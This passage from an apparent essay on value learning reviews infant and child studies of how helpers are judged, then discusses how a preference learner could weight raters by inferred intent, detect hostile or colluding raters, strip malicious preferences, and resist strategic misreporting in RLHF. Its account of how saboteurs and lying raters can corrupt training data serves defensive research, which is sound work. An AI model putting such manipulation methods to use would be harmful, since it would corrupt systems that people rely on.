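This example assumes the learner knows that the source has no special tie to Ben, which it usually won't know. Suppose instead that a partial source has close ties to a third of the people it meets, and helps them with probability 0.9 and everyone else with probability 0.3. A new person's chance of getting help is still 0.5 on average, but repeated help to Ben may now mean only that he is one of the people the source has close ties to.

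| After helping Ann five times, the source also helps | Probability of a kind disposition |
|---|---|
| Ben once | 0.64 |
| Ben five times | 0.75 |
| Ben and Cara once each | 0.76 |
| Five new people once each | 0.95 |

The probability never rises above 0.75, however often the source helps Ben. Helping two people once each is better evidence than helping one person a hundred times, so the variety of recipients matters much more than the number of acts.

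This is a difficulty for a learner that studies people's messages or work records, because people mostly help a few friends and colleagues. The records therefore contain many helpful acts but few recipients. Help given to strangers whom the helper did not choose is more useful evidence. A support worker, for example, helps whichever caller is next in the queue, although the worker's salary is then a rival explanation for the help.

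### Whom infants expect a helper to help

In *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships*, Pepe, Woo and colleagues (2026) tested which of the two inferences infants make. They ran four preregistered experiments, each with 52 infants aged 14 or 15 months, and timed how long the infants looked at each event.

The first experiment used the design described earlier, in which one character helps a recipient on a hill, another hinders it, and each later moves a wall out of the recipient's way. Infants looked longer when the former hinderer moved the wall (20.9 seconds) than when the former helper did (17.2 seconds). The effect size $d$, the average difference divided by a measure of how much infants vary, was 0.45. So they apparently expected the helper to keep helping that recipient.

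The second experiment was the same except that a lavender cone, which infants had never seen before, needed the wall moved. Infants looked for 19.4 seconds when the hinderer helped the cone and 19.6 seconds when the helper did, an effect size near zero. The results of the two experiments also differed reliably, which is better evidence than just finding an effect in one experiment and none in the other.

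It is less clear how strongly these infants favored a relationship inference. With the probabilities from the Ann and Ben example, reversed for the hinderer, an observer undecided between disposition and tie would expect the helper to help the original recipient 90% of the time and the hinderer to do so 10% of the time. For a new recipient, the figures are 70% and 30%, so the gap is half as large. If the difference in looking times shrank in proportion, the effect size would be about 0.22, which an experiment with 52 infants would detect only a little more than a third of the time. The second experiment is therefore good evidence against a firm belief that the helper is kind to everyone, but the infants may have been undecided, which would have been reasonable given that they had only seen help for one recipient.

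In the third experiment, the original recipient and a new one both needed a wall moved, and the helper chose between them. If infants thought the helper had a tie to the original recipient, we might expect them to be surprised when it chose the newcomer. They were not. They looked for 18.0 seconds when it chose the newcomer and 18.3 seconds when it chose the original recipient. Pepe and colleagues suggest that infants did not know how much the helper cared about the newcomer, which it might have liked even better. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result, and it makes the relationship account harder to refute.

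The fourth experiment tested the explanation by showing infants whom the helper preferred. Each of three characters, A, B and C, could lose a ball on a shelf out of reach. The helper fetched A's ball when A was alone, chose B when A and B both needed help, and chose C when B and C did. Infants saw each event three times, so every character got help equally often. The helper then had to choose between A and C, whom infants had never seen together. Infants looked longer when it chose A (8.7 seconds) than when it chose C (7.4 seconds; $d$ = 0.37), as though they had expected it to choose C.

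Pepe and colleagues conclude that infants placed the three recipients on a common scale of how much the helper cared about them. But an infant who remembered only which recipients had been passed over would also expect the helper to choose C, because it had passed over A three times and C never. A series of five recipients would allow a fairer test, because the second and fourth would each have been chosen and passed over equally often. Even on the simpler explanation, infants were tracking how the helper treated each recipient, and they could not have predicted its choice just from believing that it was kind in general.

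The fourth experiment also shows that infants can keep track of a helper when the other characters change, which makes it less likely that the new recipient in the second experiment merely confused them. However, the second experiment changed both the recipient and the task, and Pepe and colleagues acknowledge that the combination may have been too much for the infants.

### Evidence that infants judge more broadly

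Other researchers have found that infants do carry expectations over to new recipients. However, they tested whether infants expect a helper to divide things fairly between two strangers, rather than whether infants expect it to help someone new.

Surian, Ueno and colleagues (2018), in *Do Infants Attribute Moral Traits?*, showed a hill scene to 32 Japanese infants aged about 15 months. The helper or the hinderer then gave out two strawberries. Gill and Sommerville (2023), in *Generalizing across moral sub-domains*, used human actors with 56 infants aged 14 to 27 months. One actor helped another open a box or slammed the lid shut, then divided six cookies. Zeng, Gill and Sommerville (2026), in *Infants make moral character inferences in multi-agent social interactions*, showed 160 infants aged 12 to 24 months an attacker that chased and hit a victim until a protector stepped between them.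 One of the characters then divided four strawberries. Zeng and colleagues repeated the two most important conditions with 96 more infants.

| What the agent had done before | Looking at an unequal split | Looking at an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| Helped (Surian and colleagues) | 26.6 seconds | 9.4 seconds |
| Hindered (Surian and colleagues) | 16.0 | 17.9 |
| Helped (Gill and Sommerville) | 22.5 | 13.5 |
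| Hindered (Gill and Sommerville) | 15.8 | 17.4 |
| Protected (Zeng and colleagues, first experiment) | 16.2 | 10.7 |
| Attacked (Zeng and colleagues, first experiment) | 9.3 | 13.4 |
| Moved at random (Zeng and colleagues, first experiment) | 14.0 | 10.6 |
| Protected (Zeng and colleagues, second experiment) | 11.8 | 9.1 |
| Attacked (Zeng and colleagues, second experiment) | 12.0 | 13.1 |

In all four experiments, infants were surprised when a helper or protector treated strangers unequally. They may not have been judging its character, because infants of this age tend to expect equal splits from anybody. There is little sign that an agent's good deed raised infants' expectations of it. Their expectations of the protector did not differ reliably from their expectations of an agent that had only moved about at random, and they also expected the victim to be fair, although it had only been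 hit.

The evidence for a broad negative judgment is better. In two laboratories, infants stopped expecting fairness from hinderers, and in Zeng and colleagues' first experiment they expected less fairness from the attacker than from the wandering agent. Zeng and colleagues also describe a 2021 study by Fransisca Ting and Renée Baillargeon in which 25-month-olds stopped expecting fairness from a character that had destroyed a group member's property.

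It is less certain that infants expect a bad agent to keep behaving badly. They seemed to expect the attacker to be unfair in Zeng and colleagues' first experiment but not in the second. Gill and Sommerville found that infants who had watched an unfair split looked longer when the same actor then helped someone (21.4 seconds) than when she hindered (15.0), but this pattern did not differ statistically significantly from the one after a fair split. Surian and colleagues suggest a more modest explanation for such results, which is that infants may assume agents behave well and may stop predicting anything about one that behaves badly.

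Pepe and colleagues object that if hindering led infants to infer a bad disposition, the infants in their own second experiment should have been surprised when the hinderer helped the cone. They propose that infants see someone who hands out food as a leader or caregiver, and that a character with a known enemy seems unsuited to that role. Nobody has tested this proposal. The severity of the act may also matter, since chasing and hitting a victim is worse than blocking its way up a hill.

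The two sets of results are compatible if infants lower their expectations of an agent that does harm but don't raise them for an agent that helps one recipient. Researchers could test this directly by showing infants an agent that helps several different recipients, then measuring whether the infants expect it to help a stranger. Pepe and colleagues recommend such an experiment.

### One act out of character

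Even kind people sometimes let others down, so judging character requires weighing helpful and unhelpful acts together. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, tested whether infants can do this. Infants watched films of a bear that kept dropping its ball. One rabbit gave the ball back and another ran off with it. The two rabbits then appeared side by side for 30 seconds.

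When each rabbit had behaved the same way four times, 22 of 24 infants looked longer at the helper. In the next experiment, one rabbit behaved consistently five times, while the other did the opposite four times and switched on the fifth. In the planned analysis, infants looked somewhat longer at the rabbit that had helped more, for 12.0 seconds against 9.6. But only 27 of 48 infants looked longer at that rabbit, and the average share of looking time it received did not differ reliably from half. When the inconsistent act came first instead of last, the preference disappeared, with 35 of 69 infants looking longer at the more helpful rabbit.

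A simple statistical observer would not have had this trouble. If helpers help 90% of the time and hinderers help 10% of the time, then four helpful acts and one unhelpful act, in any order, favor a helper by 729 to 1. Woo and colleagues found no clear sign that infants noticed the switch. The infants who did best may have ignored the inconsistent rabbit and responded only to the consistent one. Difficulty with mixed evidence also seems to last well beyond infancy. In another study that Woo and colleagues describe, 4-year-olds did not distinguish inconsistent characters from consistent ones, although older children did.

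Adults can combine mixed evidence, but they do not weight it evenly. Woo and colleagues review two well-known biases. Adults show a primacy bias: when they hear a list of adjectives describing someone, the early ones influence them more. They also show a negativity bias, giving more weight to bad traits than to good ones, so a person described as both kind and dishonest makes a worse impression than an average of the two would suggest. Infants' responses to the rabbits provided only tentative evidence of a primacy bias and none of a negativity bias.

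A learner has no good reason to copy the primacy bias. If someone's disposition is stable, the order of their acts carries no information about it, and if it changes, recent acts are the better guide. The bias would also make a learner easy to exploit, because a troll could behave well until the learner had formed a view.

The negativity bias is easier to defend because bad acts can be more revealing. Suppose honest people return a lost wallet 95% of the time and dishonest people return it 60% of the time, perhaps because someone is watching. Returning the wallet then favors honesty by only about 1.6 to 1, whereas keeping it favors dishonesty by 8 to 1. A learner that uses Bayes' rule with realistic probabilities will therefore give more weight to bad acts without any special rule for them. It can also give more weight to good acts when they are costly and rare, such as donating a kidney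 to a stranger.

### When observers like the hinderer

So far, hindering has counted against an agent, but in some experiments infants preferred the hinderer. In *Not Like Me = Bad*, Hamlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2013) first let infants choose between graham crackers and green beans. Two rabbit puppets then tasted both foods. One liked the food the infant had chosen and disliked the other, and the second rabbit had the opposite tastes. One of the rabbits then played with a ball and dropped it. One dog puppet returned the ball, and another ran away with it.

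When the rabbit shared the infant's taste, all eight 14-month-olds reached for the dog that returned the ball. When the rabbit had the opposite taste, all eight reached for the dog that took the ball. The reversal was weaker among nine-month-olds, with 75% choosing the helpful dog in the first case and 81% choosing the harmful dog in the second.

A follow-up with a neutral puppet showed that the older infants were not indifferent to what happened to the rabbit they disagreed with. Fifteen of 16 preferred the puppet that harmed it to the neutral one, and 13 of 16 preferred the neutral puppet to the one that helped it. The groups were small, and the study measured preference by which puppet the infants reached for, a measure that has done poorly in replications of the hill task. But these results are much more lopsided than most in the field.

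In *How infants and toddlers react to antisocial others*, Hamlin, Wynn and colleagues (2011) found that 8-month-olds' preferences depended on how the recipient of an act had behaved earlier. These infants preferred characters that treated a helpful individual well, but if the recipient had behaved badly toward others, they preferred characters that treated it badly. Five-month-olds preferred whoever acted kindly, whatever the recipient had done.

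In both studies infants liked someone who did harm, but this could be sound judgment only when the recipient had done wrong before. Any observer can check the recipient's record, and it affects what the act means. Taking a ball from a thief may return it to its owner or discourage the next theft, and somebody who helps a known thief may be an accomplice. The recipient's taste for green beans doesn't change the meaning of the act in this way. Two infants with different tastes who watched the same dog take the same ball would judge it by whose side it seemed to be on. They would reach opposite conclusions, so at least one of them must be wrong about the dog's character.

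Hindering a wrongdoer is usually weaker evidence of hostility than hindering an innocent person, but it still isn't usually evidence of good character. Suppose that hostile people hinder everyone 90% of the time, while kind people hinder innocent recipients 10% of the time and wrongdoers 60% of the time. Hindering an innocent recipient then favors hostility by 9 to 1, while hindering a wrongdoer favors it by only 1.5 to 1. Hindering a wrongdoer is evidence of good character only if kind people are more likely to do it than hostile people, as might happen if the wrongdoers are friends of the hostile people.

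Hindering a wrongdoer counts as justice only if the hinderer also knows about the wrongdoing. Someone who robs a stranger is not administering justice, even if the stranger later turns out to be a thief. *Infants Distinguish Antisocial Actions Directed towards Fair and Unfair Agents* (Meristo and Surian, 2014) reports that infants looked longer when an agent acted antisocially toward someone who had shared unfairly than toward someone who had shared fairly. But this agent had been absent during the sharing, so it may not have known who had been unfair. The infants may also have looked longer because the unfair sharer was unpleasant, and not because they approved of the antisocial act.

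A value learner could become biased without anyone intending it. If most of its early data come from one side of a political dispute, it may start to treat obstructing the other side as helping. An engineer can check for this by swapping the two sides in a description of an otherwise identical act. The system's verdict should differ if the swap changes what somebody did to others, but not if it changes only what they like or whom they vote for.

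### Helping with the wrong goal

A learner can identify the recipient's goal, the helper's intention and even the helper's general disposition correctly, and still be wrong to conclude that the helper means well. Three cases show how:

- A driver waits outside a house, at some risk, while a friend burgles it.
- A doctor refuses to prescribe an addictive painkiller that a patient is begging for.
- A parent carries a screaming toddler away from a box of knives.

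If the learner counts only what the recipient is trying to get, it will infer a positive care weight for the getaway driver and negative ones for the doctor and the parent. A system that trusted people on this basis would learn from the driver and ignore the doctor.

The learner misjudges the driver partly because it considers only one recipient. It could also consider the householder and notice that the driver puts little or no weight on the householder's losses. But it would then need to compare the burglar's gain with the householder's loss, and to decide whether a desire for other people's property should count at all. It cannot settle either question by observing the driver's behavior.

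The learner misjudges the doctor and the parent because it assumes that people always benefit from getting what they want. To recognize that both mean well, it has to know that addiction and deep cuts are worse for people than disappointment.

Children gradually learn to make this distinction. In *Early Evaluations of Caregivers Who Help and Hinder Safe and Dangerous Goals* (2025), Tompkins and Powell told children stories about mothers whose babies wanted to reach a basket of toys or a basket of sharp tools. The mother either carried the baby closer or took it away. Children rated what she did from 0 (very bad) to 5 (very good). The table gives the average ratings from the larger of two experiments, which included 24 four-year-olds and 24 five-year-olds.

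| What the mother did | Four-year-olds | Five-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Helped the baby reach toys | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Kept the baby from toys | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Helped the baby reach sharp tools | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Kept the baby from sharp tools | 3.5 | 4.4 |

Both age groups condemned helping with the dangerous goal. Four-year-olds were less sure about the protective mother. In a separate experiment, 32 of them gave her an average rating of 3.1, not reliably above the midpoint of 2.5. Young children have similar trouble judging accomplices. Tompkins and Powell cite research in which three-year-olds approved of people who agreed to help with antisocial goals, while five-year-olds thought better of people who hindered them.

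The researchers also told stories about balloons, which look harmless but are a choking hazard. They first asked the children whether balloons were safe for babies, and did not tell them what the mothers thought. In the experiment with 32 four-year-olds, half said that balloons were safe. These children gave an average rating of 4.3 to the mother who helped the baby reach a balloon and 1.1 to the mother who took the balloon away. The other half gave average ratings of 2.4 and 2.1. The children heard the same stories and rated the mothers differently because of their own beliefs about balloons.

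This creates a circular problem for a value learner that is meant to learn from people with good intentions. To recognize good intentions, it must already know which goals are acceptable, which is part of what it is meant to learn. Better inference about goals does not solve the problem, because a learner that inferred perfectly what the burglar wanted and how much the driver cared about him would rate the driver's goodwill even more highly.

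### Starting from a few values

The strongest reply is that the learner may need to start with only a few values that nearly everyone shares, from which it can work out others. This reply builds on de Font-Reaulx's argument that a learner can infer values from other values as well as from behavior. For example, he is highly confident that a cousin of Emmanuel Macron does not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He has never seen the cousin near a scorpion, but he assumes that the cousin values health, which a scorpion would endanger.

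His formula for the value of an outcome $o$ adds what the outcome is worth in itself to its effects on other things the person cares about:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

The impact on $x_i$ is how much better or worse the person can expect to do on $x_i$ if $o$ happens than if it doesn't. Suppose the patient values relief from the painkiller at 2 and addiction at −30, and the drug would raise the chance of addiction from 1% to 20%. The impact of the added addiction risk is $-30 \times (0.20 - 0.01)$, or −5.7, so getting the drug is worth $2 - 5.7 = -3.7$ to the patient. By the patient's own values, the doctor is helping by refusing the prescription. The learner can reach this conclusion from how the patient feels about pain and addiction and some medical facts, without a prior opinion about doctors who refuse prescriptions.

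The learner could then start with clear cases, such as keeping babies away from knives, and use them to find sources who seem to mean well. Those sources could teach it about less obvious cases, which would help it judge more sources. Children seem to begin with clear cases too, since the four-year-olds who were certain about sharp tools were divided about balloons. The learner would need some values before it could learn more, but in principle this is no worse than a child needing some words to learn others.

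This reply works better for the doctor and the parent than for the driver. The formula describes what one person values, and the burglar's values may fit together. He wants the jewelry because he wants money, and he wants money for his rent. To see that the driver is helping with something wrong, the learner also needs a principle for conflicts between people, even if it is only that the householder's interests count as much as the burglar's. Whoever chooses the starting values has to include such a principle and decide whom it covers. If it leaves out animals or foreigners, for example, the learner will see people who harm them as simply helping whoever benefits.

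Errors in the starting values can also reinforce themselves. If the learner wrongly approves of a goal, it will trust people who help others pursue that goal, and those people will probably tell it that the goal is fine. One precaution is to choose sources for each question based on their behavior in unrelated matters. To judge whether a business practice is fair, for example, the learner could consult people who have shown goodwill outside business, rather than people it trusts because they helped firms adopt the practice.

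It is also hard to say who is helping when a person's wants rest on false beliefs. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI should help someone smoke if they would not want to smoke knowing how harmful it was, and leaves the question open. If we go by what the smoker actually wants, a friend who buys the cigarettes is helping and a friend who hides them is hindering, but the reverse is true if we go by what the smoker would want with accurate beliefs. If the smoker knows the risks and still prefers to smoke, the friend who hides the cigarettes can no longer appeal to the smoker's own values.

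## Weighting what people teach by their inferred intent

If a value learner has a rough estimate of each source's intent despite these difficulties, it could drop the sources who probably mean harm. Alternatively, it could keep everyone's data but give less weight to the sources it distrusts, or keep all of a source's preferences except any desire for other people to do badly.

The choice depends on what the learner needs the source for. A source can be a witness, whose labels are evidence about which answer is correct or which act is kind, or a beneficiary, whose interests the system is meant to serve. Ignoring a hostile witness is ordinary caution, so dropping or weighting suits witnesses. Removing only the malice suits beneficiaries, because ignoring a hostile one would mean disregarding their interest in food, sleep and medical care, which is a harsh penalty for being unkind. People who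 rate chatbots are usually both witnesses and beneficiaries, because developers use the same labels to learn what is true and what people like.

Dropping sources is crude even when they are witnesses. If the learner drops anyone who is more than 50% likely to be hostile, a source's weight falls from full to zero between 49% and 51%. Dropping can also waste information, since a rater who reliably picks the worse of two answers reveals which is better. *Toward a Robust Crowd-labeling Framework using Expert Evaluation and Pairwise Comparison* (2016) raises this possibility for labelers it classes as malicious.

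### One likelihood for values and intentions

A designer could choose weights by hand, but it is safer to derive them from a model of how each kind of source behaves. A mixture model assumes that the data come from several types of source and that nobody knows which source is of which type. For the comparisons that preference learners use, the probability of everything the learner has seen is

$$P(D, B \mid r) = \prod_j \sum_z \pi_z\, P(B_j \mid z) \prod_{n \in D_j} P(y_n \mid r, z)$$

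Here $D$ is all the labels, $D_j$ is the labels from source $j$, $B$ is how the sources have treated other people, and $r$ is the reward function the learner wants to find. The remaining terms describe the types:

- $\pi_z$ is the share of sources who are of type $z$, which can be sincere, careless or hostile.
- $P(B_j \mid z)$ is the probability that a source of that type would treat other people as source $j$ has. Helping and hindering enter the calculation here.
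- $P(y_n \mid r, z)$ is the probability that a source of that type would give label $y_n$. If $d$ is the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one, this is $\sigma(\beta d)$ for a sincere source, $1/2$ for a careless one and $\sigma(-\beta d)$ for a hostile one.

The sum over types is outside the product over labels, so a source has the same type for every label. One suspicious label therefore lowers the learner's confidence in all the source's other labels. The product over sources treats the sources as independent, which is wrong if trolls coordinate.

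The learner searches for the reward function that maximizes this expression and estimates each source's type at the same time. The same calculation gives each source a weight. When the learner scores two answers equally, a new label moves the scores in proportion to this weight, which is the probability that the source is sincere minus the probability that the source is hostile. A source who is 70% likely to be sincere, 20% careless and 10% hostile has a weight of 0.6. If sincerity and hostility are equally likely, the weight is zero. If hostility is more likely, the weight is negative, and the learner treats the source's choice as evidence for the other answer.

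Negative weights are risky when the only evidence of hostility is how somebody treats strangers. Suppose 80% of raters are sincere and 20% are hostile, and a hostile person would be nine times as likely as a sincere one to have behaved as a particular rater did. The probability that this rater is hostile is then 69%, and the weight is −0.38. The learner would reverse this rater's labels, even though they may be honest. This model is based on the assumption that people who are nasty to strangers also sabotage their labels, but plenty of unpleasant people do their jobs properly. Until somebody measures how often the two go together, a cautious designer would let bad behavior reduce a weight to zero but no further.

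Existing methods leave out $B$ and judge sources by their labels alone. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives each worker $s$ a competence $\beta_s$ between −1 and 1. The probability that the worker prefers item $w$ to item $l$ is $\sigma(\beta_s(r_w - r_l))$, so a worker at 1 follows the true scores, a worker at 0 answers at random and a worker at −1 follows the scores in reverse. The algorithm estimates the competences and scores together, without questions whose answers are known. It outperformed several other methods on real and synthetic data and still performed well when there were many spammers.

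An older method they describe, Crowd-BT, also uses a mixture, but within each worker. On every comparison, the worker follows the true scores with some probability and the reversed scores otherwise. The difference matters for detecting sabotage, because someone with limited skill should stop making mistakes once the question is easy enough, while an occasional saboteur may keep making them. For example, a worker with a competence of 0.5 in the newer model looks much like a Crowd-BT worker who follows the true scores 80% of the time when two items are 1 point apart. They pick the better item 62% and 64% of the time, respectively. When the items are 6 points apart, the figures are 95% and 80%.

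Both methods measure skill rather than intent. Shejole and colleagues attribute unreliable labels to ignorance, lack of effort and the wish to earn money quickly, and they call a worker at −1 adversarial. But a worker who misread the instructions and thought 1 was the best score would also end up at −1. *Toward a Robust Crowd-labeling Framework using Expert Evaluation and Pairwise Comparison* calls both kinds of worker malicious because their labels look the same. Reversing the labels works equally well for both on the current task, but carrying the negative weight over to the next task would be a mistake, because the confused worker may have understood the new instructions.

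### When hostile raters are the majority

Judging raters by their labels also works only if most of them are sincere. Suppose sincere raters pick the better of two answers 80% of the time and hostile raters pick it 20% of the time. If 20% of raters are hostile, the better answer gets $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2$, or 68%, of the votes. A learner can then find the hostile raters by checking who often disagrees with the majority.

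If 60% of raters are hostile, the better answer gets only 44% of the votes, so in a large crowd the majority backs the worse answer. Hostile raters agree with the majority 80% of the time and sincere raters 20%. A learner that infers intent from agreement with the majority therefore labels the sincere raters hostile.

Weighting then does more damage than a simple vote. The worse answer wins a simple vote by 56% to 44%, but it gets 80% if the learner reverses the votes of the supposed saboteurs. Adding raters to a simple vote would not help, because the better answer wins in only about 11% of random panels of 101 raters from this population, and almost never in panels of 1,001.

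The mixture model has the same weakness if it uses only labels. Reversing every score in $r$ and exchanging the sincere and hostile types leaves the probability of every label unchanged. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror-image problem for a crowd instead of one person. Doubling all the scores and halving all the competences also changes nothing, and Shejole and colleagues deal with this related ambiguity by fixing the average and spread of the scores. But reversed scores have the same spread, so something else has to determine the direction, such as an assumption that most workers are competent. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explicitly assumes that honest annotators do better than guessing and that there are enough of them. It also assumes that adversaries can't see the honest annotators' answers, which is false on any website that displays its votes.

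The alternative is to have some trusted data. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) consider a manager who asks many people to rate many items, when possibly fewer than half of the raters are reliable and the rest may collude. The unreliable raters could copy the reliable ones' ratings, but with the items shuffled. Both groups would then be equally consistent, so the manager couldn't tell which to believe without rating some items personally.

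Their solution works because reliable raters roughly agree with one another and so form a large cluster. If at least a fifth of the raters are reliable, there can be at most five separate clusters of that size. The manager compares each cluster with a few ratings of their own and keeps the best match. Two raters may have no items in common, so the actual algorithm finds this structure by filling in the missing ratings. The manager's workload grows with the accuracy required, but not with the number of raters or items. Ignoring minor factors, halving the acceptable error requires four times as many ratings from the manager and sixteen times as many from each rater. Halving the share of reliable raters requires eight times as many from each rater.

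Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) extend the idea beyond ratings in *Learning from Untrusted Data*. In what they call semi-verified learning, a small trusted data set lets a learner extract accurate information from a much larger one, even when only a fraction of the larger set is genuine.

In the example with 60% hostile raters, a few trusted questions are enough to distinguish most sincere raters from hostile ones. With three questions, a rater who answers all of them correctly is 98% likely to be sincere, and one who gets all of them wrong is 99% likely to be hostile. This works only if hostile raters can't recognize the trusted questions, because otherwise they will answer those correctly and sabotage the rest.

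Records of helping could serve the same purpose as trusted questions, because exchanging the sincere and hostile types would change $P(B_j \mid z)$. The best argument for using them is that they could reveal a hostile majority that no analysis of labels can detect. But the learner needs information about how sincere and hostile people treat others, and it must come from outside the crowd being judged. Trusted data also reflect the views of whoever supplied them. The manager's ratings identify the raters who agree with the manager, and on a contested moral question those aren't necessarily the raters who mean well.

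### Good teachers who do not mean well

Intent should matter more for some kinds of evidence than for others. When people choose whom to learn from, they often consider whether the other person has the same goal. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, studied this with a computer game in which a player had to reach a particular treasure chest. Colored barriers blocked some chests, and the player needed an amulet to pass, but only one wizard of each color had an amulet. Another character knew where the amulets were. On each turn the player could watch that character take a step, for a small penalty, or move, for a larger one.

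Their model infers which chest the other character is heading for, predicts what the player could learn by watching, and compares that benefit with the effort of searching alone. Its predictions of how long people would watch had a correlation of 0.83 with their behavior. On one map, players stopped watching after about four steps, when it became clear that nothing else on the character's route would help them. An observer that did not infer goals would have had to keep watching until the character reached a wizard or stopped at its chest.

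The character in this game is neither kind nor unkind, because nothing it does affects the player. A thief looking for the same amulet would teach the player just as well, as long as the thief didn't know anyone was watching. Ying and colleagues therefore measure usefulness rather than goodwill, and a person can have either without the other. A kind person with different goals, for example, may have nothing relevant to teach.

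A value learner could apply this distinction question by question. If a hostile chemist stores two chemicals in separate cabinets, the learner has good evidence that they are dangerous together, since the chemist would suffer from storing them wrongly. If the same chemist tells a stranger that the two are safe to mix, the learner should be much more doubtful. Bad intent weakens the evidence from what people do for their own reasons less than the evidence from what they say to influence others. A learner that gave each source a single weight would treat both kinds of evidence alike.

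### Removing the wish to harm

The learner needs a way to keep most of a beneficiary's preferences but discard the malicious ones. Suppose Alice has to choose between two outcomes, and her care weight $\rho$ for Bob is −0.5, so she loses half a point for every point he gets.

| Outcome | Alice gets | Bob gets | Value to Alice with ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Y | 4 | 0 | 4 |

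Alice picks Y, giving up 1 point so that Bob loses 5. A preference learner that ignores Bob's payoff would conclude that she prefers what she gets under Y. A learner that accounts for it and removes the malice term infers that X is better for her, because she gets 5 points instead of 4. This learner still serves Alice without helping her hurt Bob.

The idea comes from the economist John Harsanyi's *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*. As a preference utilitarian, Harsanyi defined the good of society by adding up how well people's own preferences are satisfied. He first replaced people's actual preferences with the ones they would have if they knew the facts and reasoned carefully. He then excluded "all clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice", even when they survive careful reasoning. He argued that our obligations to other people rest on general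 goodwill, and that no amount of goodwill toward one person could oblige us to help that person hurt another out of malice. The malicious person remains a member of the moral community, but the hostile part of their personality doesn't count toward the good of society.

Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) applies this to machines. Russell imagines a robot that serves several people by maximizing the sum of their utilities, and he gives each person a "caring factor" for each other person, equivalent to a care weight. He calls a negative factor negative altruism and distinguishes it from ordinary greed, where Alice wants Bob's share of the pie for herself. Following Harsanyi, he thinks designers may reasonably put a "(cautious) thumb on the scales" against negative altruism. His robot does not adopt the preferences it learns about, so it could study a sadist without becoming sadistic,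 but it might still give the sadist what they want.

One malicious person often doesn't change which option has the higher total. With Alice's malice included, X is still worth $2.5 + 5 = 7.5$ to her and Bob together, compared with 4 for Y. But if two spectators share her dislike of Bob, each of them also loses 2.5 points when he gets his 5. The total for X falls to 2.5, and the robot chooses Y. If enough people hate a small minority, adding up utilities can justify almost any treatment of it. Goodin (2010) points out in *Laundering preferences* that a theory based only on amounts of utility cannot distinguish feeding a starving person from indulging a sadist. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists antisocial preferences among the known problems with basing alignment on what people prefer.

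Malice is harder to remove than the example suggests, because choices do not always reveal it. Russell argues that envy and pride are much more common than sadism and have roughly the same effect. He repeats a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, fields, animals and a child in a flood. The farmer said he was pretty happy, because his neighbor had lost his wife and all his children.

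Suppose that Alice cares about Bob with a weight $c$ but also minds, with a weight $e$, how far he is ahead of her. If $a$ and $b$ are what each of them gets, her utility is

$$a + c\,b - e\,(b - a) = (1+e)\,a + (c-e)\,b$$

Her choices show only the ratio at which she trades $a$ against $b$, which is $(c-e)/(1+e)$. This ratio is 0.5 if she cares a lot and is a little envious ($c = 0.8$, $e = 0.2$), and also if she cares less and is not envious ($c = 0.5$, $e = 0$). Without the envy, she would accept a loss of 0.8 to give Bob 1 point in the first case but only 0.5 in the second, and the learner cannot tell the two cases apart from her choices. Russell makes this point in words, and adds that pride and envy may be important to people's self-esteem, so removing them could have unintended effects.

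A simpler rule would remove every care weight, kind or unkind, and count only what people want for themselves. It would also stop popular people from counting more. If the weights are kept and ten friends each give Bob's welfare a weight of 0.5, a gain of 1 point for Bob adds 6 to the total, while the same gain for someone without friends adds 1. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, objects to such multiple counting. He would exclude pure concern for other people's welfare but include the happiness people feel when others are happy. Applied to malice, his distinction would exclude Alice's wish that Bob do badly but count the distress she feels when he does well. Harsanyi would exclude both the wish and the distress.

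Somebody also has to decide what counts as malice. A campaigner who wants a factory owner to fail may only want a clean river. The learner could check by asking whether she would still want the owner to fail if the factory stopped polluting. A burglary victim who wants the burglar in prison is a harder case. The victim wants to be safe but may also want the burglar to suffer, and people disagree about whether that is malice or justice. Harsanyi conceded in a footnote that there was no clear formal criterion for separating legitimate from illegitimate interests.

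Without a criterion for malice, whoever defines it has a good deal of power. A government could class the wish to see its ministers lose office as malice, and a company could do the same with its critics' wishes. The safest rule is probably a narrow one that removes a preference only when the person would give something up just to make somebody else worse off. This rule would miss a lot of malice, but it would be hard to use against political opponents.

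Some philosophers think that excluding any preference is unfair. J. J. C. Smart argued that even a sadist's pleasure is not bad in itself, and that we are repelled by it because sadists do harm. On this view the robot should count both Alice's pleasure and Bob's loss, and act on whichever is larger. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted to ignore all preferences about what other people get, because counting them makes people's prospects depend on how well liked they are. H. L. A. Hart replied that ignoring some of a person's preferences fails to give that person equal concern.

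Hart's objection is strongest when the excluded preference is central to somebody's life, as a religious person's hopes for their community might be. It is much weaker against excluding spite. Alice would be asking for help taking 5 points from Bob, whose claim to equal concern is at least as strong as hers. If the system ignored only her spite, she would also keep her full claim to everything she wants for herself, which she would lose if it dropped her data.

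### Raters who lie to get their way

The hostile sources discussed so far behave the same way whatever the learner does with their data. But people who know how a system uses their answers may change those answers, even without malice. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who want the final system to suit them and will misreport their preferences if it helps. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by lying.

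They prove that two recent methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof, and that with one of them a single lying rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, one rater disagrees with all the others and gains a large influence over the final system by exaggerating a preference about a feature of the answers that nobody cares about.

A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences. In the worst case, such a method with $k$ raters achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average welfare, or 1% with 100 raters. The proof uses a classic theorem that a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either let one voter decide everything or consider only two fixed options. Both kinds of rule can fail to choose what nearly everyone wants.

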